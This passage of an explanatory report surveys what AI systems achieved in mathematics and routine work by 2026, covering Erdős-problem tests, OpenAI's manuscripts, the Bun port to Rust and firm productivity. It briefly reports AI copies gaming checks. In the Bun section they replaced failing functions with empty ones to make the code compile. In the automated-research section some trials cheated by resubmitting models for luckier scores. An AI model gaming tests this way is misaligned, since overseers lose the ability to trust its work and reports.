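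The sixth number is much harder to find. Whether some six-state machines ever stop depends on questions that resemble the Collatz problem, an unsolved puzzle about repeatedly halving or tripling numbers, so adding computers wouldn't help with those machines.

### Twenty-two million small questions

In 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao invited anyone interested to help settle 22,033,636 small algebra questions. They concern rules for combining two things, x and y, into a third, written x ◇ y. A rule may obey laws such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x, which means that order doesn't matter. Tao's project listed 4,694 laws that use the ◇ sign at most four times and asked, for each of the 4,694² ordered pairs, whether a rule that obeys the first law must also obey the second.

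The game rock, paper, scissors answers one of them. Let x ◇ y be whichever of the two wins. Order doesn't matter, so the rule obeys the law above. But (rock ◇ paper) ◇ scissors is scissors, while rock ◇ (paper ◇ scissors) is rock. So the placement of brackets can matter even when order doesn't.

*The Equational Theories Project* (2025) reports that 8,178,279 of the implications, or 37.12%, are true. Most of these follow from others by symmetry and simple logic. If law A implies law B and B implies C, then A implies C, and every implication has a mirror image in which each x ◇ y becomes y ◇ x. Only 10,657 of the true implications needed a direct proof, and existing theorem-proving programs could find most of those. To disprove an implication, a computer can look for a small counterexample like rock, paper, scissors. But the number of possible rules grows from 19,683 for three objects to about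 4 billion for four and about 3 × 10^17 for five, so the contributors had to find cleverer ways to construct the largest counterexamples.

They checked all 22 million answers in Lean, so volunteers who had never met could rely on each other's work. One gap remains in the version of the problem restricted to finite sets of objects, where they could not determine whether 820 or 822 more implications hold. Others have since reused the project's tools. For example, *Lattice of 456 semigroup varieties from equations of order up to 4* (2026) reuses its code for turning a theorem prover's output into Lean.

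Ordinary programs did the searching in all five cases, so none of them measures what AI copies can do. The copies could help more with the work around the search, such as writing and testing a program for each awkward family of cases and translating arguments into a form that a proof assistant accepts. This work took most of the people's time in the two online projects.

### How little a thousand times more computing buys

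Abundant computing helps surprisingly little with searches that try every possibility. Adding one number to a set doubles the ways to split it into two groups, so a thousand times as many computers could handle only ten more numbers, and a million times as many only twenty more. Good solvers do much better because one choice forces others, but their work usually still grows exponentially. A chess game starts with 32 pieces, and going from just six pieces to seven multiplies the number of positions by about a hundred.

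Symmetry doesn't prevent this growth, because it only divides the total by a fixed amount, such as 2 for swapping the groups or 8 for rotating and reflecting the chessboard. The largest reductions came from ideas that changed what the computer had to search, such as Appel and Haken's finite list.

### Sixty-eight problems at $300 each

AI systems can now look for such ideas themselves. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested five models on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website of problems that Paul Erdős posed or popularized. From the 652 still unsolved, he chose those he thought most interesting and difficult, including only problems whose solution by a person would deserve publication in a leading journal.

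Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to submit a Lean proof of the conjecture or its negation. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, in attempts that cost $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra's whole run cost about $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution.

Adamczewski and Bloom then let Astra try again, often with more money. These attempts were less systematic, but they show what repetition adds:

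| Conjecture | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, on sets with distinct sums | False | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74, on nearly two-colorable networks | False | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126, on prime factors of sums | True | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548, on trees inside networks | True | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571, on how dense networks can be | True | 1 of 3 | $617 |
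| 56 others | Unsolved | 0 of 172 | None |

All the attempts together cost more than $220,000. Repetition clearly helps with a problem that one attempt in three solves, since at least one of ten attempts would then succeed about 98% of the time. Its effect on the other 56 problems, each of which Astra tried two to five times, is harder to predict. The chance of success per attempt could be zero, but even at 10%, five attempts would all fail more than half the time.

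By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page that tracks the same set. Many of the solutions came from manuscripts that OpenAI released in October.

### Whether Astra's methods were known

The five solutions use mostly ordinary tools. Conjecture 548, which dates from 1962, states that a network with enough links must contain every tree (a network without loops) of a given size. Astra's proof counts a set of arrangements in two different ways. Students learn this technique, but for more than sixty years nobody had found the right thing to count. The method is therefore new, though almost all of its steps were already known.

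Conjecture 1 is the best example of an unexpected answer. No two different selections from the set 3, 5, 6, 7 have the same sum. This is also true of the powers of two 1, 2, 4, 8, but their largest member is 8 rather than 7. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that the largest member of such a set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest member can be as small a fraction of 2^n as you like. No search through examples could have shown this, because the claim covers sets of every size.

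Adamczewski and Bloom are cautious about how new any of this is, since an overlooked small change to an existing method may solve even a famous problem, and experts may need a long time to tell whether a proof contains a significant new idea. Bloom also says that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved earlier were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. Those earlier solutions are better evidence for the claim about routine labor than the five from Astra.

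### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. These are the solutions to more than 300 open questions mentioned earlier, and they form 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt, so the model did not get them by trying millions of cases. If each group answers one problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems, though OpenAI has not published the model's failures.

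Computers had fully checked fewer than half of the main results. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* put the share released with formal proofs at about a third. By late November it was about 42%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which cites OpenAI's repository. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error in one had spoiled the other two, which depended on it. OpenAI revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the unchecked proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

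A formal proof can also prove something other than what its accompanying paper claims. The Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found this mismatch in OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper.

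It is too early to tell how many of the 722 manuscripts rely on known methods, partly because some are so hard to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who looked up one of his favorite problems and found the paper unintelligible. OpenAI's earlier results had clearer origins. Quanta Magazine reports that AI produced the Navier–Stokes solution by relying heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed and that most others in the field were not using.

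### Questions without a cheap check

Even in mathematics, checking a proof by computer can take a lot of work. An OpenAI model's proof about distances between points, which settled another famous Erdős problem, was 18 pages long. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), mainly because it had to prove from scratch a deep theorem that the paper could cite.

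The time needed to formalize proofs is falling quickly. Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic's agents took 11 days in September to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and by November they could do it in 30 hours. Formalizing a finished proof is largely routine, so abundant labor may soon make proofs easy to check across much of mathematics. It can't make answers easy to check when people can't state the question precisely, as with which theory of a disease deserves more attention.

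### Surprising answers and important ones

The product of two random fifty-digit numbers is almost certainly a result nobody has had before, but it is of no use to anyone. An answer is surprising if people expected something else or had no good way to guess it. It is important if it changes what they can go on to do or understand. Mathematicians had expected the four-color theorem to be true, but it was important to them because the attempts to prove it produced ideas they still use. The 549-move checkmate was surprising but is of little use even to chess players, since under the usual rules a game is a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The number 7,825 matters less than the techniques that Heule and colleagues developed to find it.

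Exhaustive computation tends to produce surprising answers more often than important ones, because people choose its questions partly by whether a computer can finish them. AI systems that write general proofs can take on a wider range of questions, and some of OpenAI's claims, such as a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture about the limits of fast algorithms, would be very important if they hold up. But Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of the manuscripts in his area and found only seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A computer had verified one of the seven.

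Choosing a question may be harder than answering it. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, discovering the statement of a crucial intermediate result is often much harder than proving it. Their test can't measure the ability to choose questions, because Erdős and others had already asked them. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model chose some of its own questions, since a few were very specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about this.

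## What AI systems doing routine work at scale have delivered so far

Since 2025, companies have been able to buy routine cognitive labor from AI systems by the hour, and a few have bought a lot of it. The gains are large on single tasks, larger on some whole projects, much smaller for firms, and hard to find in national economies.

### Single tasks

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, studies have found productivity gains of 14–15% in customer support and 26% in software development, and a 50% gain in marketing output. The gains are largest in structured work whose results are easy to monitor, which includes a lot of routine work. Some newer trials found larger gains. Rinehart cites a 2026 experiment with 137 law students in which AI tools raised productivity by 50–130% on five of six realistic legal tasks.

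These gains were measured in controlled comparisons, which matters because people judge their own gains badly. In a 2025 trial by METR, also described in Rinehart's testimony, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards thought it had cut their time by 20%. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but the programmers' mistake is a reason to be careful with figures based on what staff report.

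Anthropic's Economic Index found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer. Someone who wants AI to do a year's work therefore has to divide it into pieces short enough for the AI to do reliably, and find a way to catch the failures.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a widely used program that runs code written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory by hand. When they forget, the program wastes memory, and when they do it twice, it can crash. Rust, a newer language, refuses to compile most code with such mistakes. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how copies of Claude translated all 535,496 lines:

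1. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to turning each Zig pattern into Rust. Other copies worked out when the program should release each piece of data.
2. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.
3. For each file, one copy wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes without seeing the writer's reasoning, and a fourth made the corrections.
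4. The first full version produced about 16,000 compiler errors. Sixty-four copies divided them up and fixed them.
5. The copies then ran Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks, and repaired the code until every test passed.

Sumner ran about 50 of these automated workflows over 11 days, which cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year to do the same work. By that estimate, AI was 33 times as fast, and if each engineer cost $400,000 a year, it did the job for about a seventh of the price.

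Translating code is routine in the sense used here, but the copies still needed supervision. At first they used commands that disrupted one another's work. Later, when told to make the code compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty ones. Sumner watched for such problems and changed the instructions rather than correcting the code himself.

The port also introduced 19 known errors despite passing a million checks. Most arose where Zig and Rust look alike but behave differently, and all have since been fixed. One came from a line that both checked a condition and did necessary work. Zig always runs such a line, but Rust leaves it out of the finished program.

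Sumner merged the new code into the main version of Bun after 11 days. On July 8, 55 days after the merge, users could download a preview, but the general release had not yet come out. The team had spent part of that time on security reviews and further improvements. If engineers working by hand had needed the same 55 days after their year of translation, the port would have reached that stage about 6 times faster with AI, rather than 33 times.

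The new code seems to work. Sumner reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has run on it since June 17, and the programmer Simon Willison, checking this claim, found the new version in his own copy in July (Willison 2026). But Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and the estimate of three engineers for a year is his own.

Sumner also says that the team would never have done the port by hand, because it could not have improved Bun or fixed its bugs during the year the work would have taken. So the company gained a better program from AI, rather than saving three years of engineers' labor. The new version uses far less memory in some long-running jobs, is about 20% smaller on two systems and ran 2–5% faster in most of his tests. Those improvements are presumably worth less to the company than a year of its engineers' work, or it would have paid for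 them before.

### Twelve medical reviews in two days

Systematic reviews are another kind of work that people often put off. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025), Christian Cao and colleagues used AI to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews in two days. They equate this with about twelve years of human work. At 1,110 hours per review, a figure from time logs that Borah and colleagues cite, the total would be closer to seven years.

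In three of the twelve Cochrane reviews, the update changed whether a main result was statistically significant, so a familiar method gave new answers. But Cochrane's reviewers had already chosen the questions and decided which studies should count, and doctors still have to decide whether to change what they do. Cao and colleagues also built the system they were testing.

### Automated researchers and 28 people

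This approach can also be used for research with a clear score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner, two of whom list Anthropic as an affiliation, asked copies of Claude Opus 4.8 to find training methods that would make small language models behave better. They chose ten kinds of bad behavior, such as lying under pressure and agreeing with a user's false belief, each with several public tests.

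The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect test score it closed. If a model passed 60% of a test before training and 80% after, the method had closed half of the gap. They multiplied the shares from all the tests and took a root, so a method that brought no improvement on even one test scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

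Five copies of an AI system worked on each behavior for up to two days and shared their results. Each trial used one chip for about half an hour. The best methods reduced all ten behaviors, including on a test the copies had never seen and on larger models.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method, which Chen and colleagues then carried out. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven behaviors the researchers covered, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. A copy of the AI cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a person.

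Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The AI figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so some of its lead is luck. If all 150 were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 2 points, the highest-scoring one would look about 5 points better than it was. Researchers at leading AI companies might also have proposed better ideas. Chen and colleagues suggest that people build the tests, AI searches for promising methods, and people refine what it finds.

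Most of the search was routine. On the problem of models agreeing with false beliefs, 98% of the copies' methods trained the model on its own better answers, building on a published approach. Starting the copies from a human researcher's idea did not help, which suggests that judgment matters less when a trial takes half an hour and gives a clear score. About 2.4% of the trials involved cheating, usually by resubmitting the same model to try for a higher score by chance.

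The approach depends on those quick trials. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures have no test yet, and that others may appear only after an AI system has worked for days. If each trial took two days, the five copies would have had time for only five trials instead of about 150. Copies of the same model had no score to aim at when they wrote the two papers that Kirgis and colleagues' graders rejected.

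In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviors, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. But the early version had already received some training of this kind, and the audit did not cover other kinds of bad behavior.

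### What AI companies report about themselves

AI companies use more of this labor than anyone else. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In one case, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut a type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years.

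The company also publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either leads or does large parts under close direction, and none of the work goes ahead without people.

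If these were shares of people's working time, and Claude made the work it leads ten times faster and the other shared work twice as fast while the last tenth stayed the same, research and development would go a little more than twice as fast. The two speed-ups are only guesses, but they show that AI can have a large role in the work and still produce a modest gain overall.

Anthropic thinks that AI rarely advances through sudden insights, and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. So even if Claude never develops good research taste, people could concentrate on choosing directions, which Anthropic puts at less than a tenth of the work. By Amdahl's law, handing over the rest could make the work more than ten times faster. Nobody at the company has reported a gain that large. According to Mint, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research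 and engineering at any one time in August, but it has not shown that AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues think AI's feedback into AI research is still too weak to sustain itself.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. But people had to step in on more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). If each intervention takes half an hour, one person can make 16 in a working day, enough to supervise about 30 such tasks, so running thousands of copies would take many supervisors.

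The technology writer Ramez Naam is more skeptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, even as its models improved on other measures.

The companies produced nearly all of these figures themselves. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude study how people and AI did them, and had a separate copy of Claude grade how far AI had taken over. If Claude tends to overestimate its own contribution, its grades may be biased in the same way. Both companies also benefit when investors and customers think their systems are powerful.

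Chan and colleagues propose measures that are harder to exaggerate, such as the number of research staff and the share of research spending that goes to computing and equipment instead of people. They suggest companies could report sensitive figures confidentially to governments.

### From more code to more software

Outside the AI companies, the clearest evidence of how gains shrink before they reach final output comes from software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

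The drop from 180% to 30% is about what we would expect from Amdahl's law. Based on the Microsoft survey, developers could work at most 1.3 times as fast if writing, debugging and reviewing code took no time. The match may be partly a coincidence, since the two studies cover different people, but both suggest that most of the work of releasing software is not work on the code itself.

Activity counts may also rise without much extra work being done. Anthropic notes that GitHub, the website where programmers store most of the world's shared code, recorded about a billion saved changes in 2025 and was receiving 275 million a week by mid-2026. That rate would produce about 14 times the 2025 total in a year, but the amount of useful software being produced has probably not grown nearly as much.

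Rinehart cites a 2026 study of more than 12,000 companies in Europe and the United States, which found that adopting AI raised output per worker by about 4%. Because successful companies may be more likely to adopt AI, the researchers predicted each European firm's adoption from that of similar American firms. Output per worker rose at medium-sized and large firms, but small firms showed no clear effect.

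Two surveys in Denmark, from late 2023 and 2024, found even smaller effects. They covered 25,000 workers in eleven occupations whose employers often encouraged them to use AI chatbots. On average, the workers saved 2.8% of their time, or about an hour a week, and the researchers found no effect on pay or employment in any of the occupations.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* finds that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion now use AI agents on a large scale, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%. The agents may add little, or competition may pass the gains on to customers, in which case profits would understate what AI contributes.

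Many firms do not use AI. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) cites US Census data in which the share of firms using it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. If 22% of firms each became 4% more productive, productivity across the economy would rise by about 0.9%. The true figure could be higher, since large firms are more likely to use AI. But even a 4% gain at every firm would equal only about two years of ordinary productivity growth.

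| What people measured | Gain |
|---|---|
| Law students, on five of six tasks | 50–130% more work per hour |
| Bun port, up to merging the code | About 33 times faster, by the engineer's estimate |
| Bun port, up to the July preview | About 6 times faster, on the same estimate |
| Software: coding activity | Up to 180% more |
| Software: releases | 30% more |
| Firms that use AI | 4% more output per worker |
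| Whole economy, by the calculation above | About 0.9% more output |

These figures cover different generations of AI. The Bun port used a model from spring 2026, while the Danish workers had the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, so some of the apparent shrinkage in gains comes from comparing newer tools in the top rows with older ones further down. The software figures are the best evidence that gains do shrink, because Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared coding with releases in a single study.

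### Where the time goes

Gains on individual tasks shrink before they reach the whole economy, for several reasons. Researchers tend to study tasks that AI does well and that are easy to score, so their results overstate the gain on a whole job. People may also spend the time they save on something else, or work less hard. And some work depends on other people. In an experiment with 7,137 workers at 66 firms, which Rinehart also cites, those who used AI spent 31% less time on email but just as much time in meetings, which a worker can't shorten alone.

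Faster work also creates backlogs at the next step. Anthropic found that its engineers could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it, and that its staff had far more new ideas and tools than they could pursue. In computer security, the company says one of its models found more than ten thousand serious weaknesses in important software within weeks, and repairing them is now the slow part.

### Lasting bottlenecks or a delay

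Economists who study weak links would expect gains to stay small as long as people do the slow steps. Others think the gains are small because firms have barely started to reorganize, and expect a delay like the one factories had with electricity.

There is some evidence for a delay. In the study of 12,000 firms, those that spent more on software and staff training gained more from AI, although they may simply be better run. In an experiment at Slovakia's central bank, staff in routine jobs gained a lot from AI, but AI helped less with highly structured, repetitive tasks than with work that needed judgment. The researchers calculated that moving people to the tasks where AI helped them most would raise total output by more than 7%, without better AI. Nobody has yet made that change and measured the result.

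Sumner's port also depended partly on reorganizing the work. He redesigned the job around copies of an AI system that checked each other and a set of tests that showed when the work was finished, rather than giving each engineer an assistant. A bank or a hospital would find this much harder, because it rarely has a million automatic checks on whether its work is right.

If delay is the problem, firms that already have AI should keep gaining for years even if the tools stop improving. If slow steps are the problem, those firms should gain once and then stall until somebody speeds up the next step. No study has followed the same firms with the same tools for long enough to tell which explanation is right. Anthropic is a useful early case because it has unusually good access to AI and strong reasons to reorganize, yet it still ran into the limits of human review within about a year.

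Some of these slow steps are themselves routine, so AI may soon take them over. Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change to its code, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. Copies of an AI can also write fixes for security weaknesses, although the owners of the affected systems still have to install them. Other steps do not involve routine cognitive labor. Software makers in Demirer, Musolff and Yang's study released more programs, but downloads did not rise in proportion, and having more copies write code would not have changed that.
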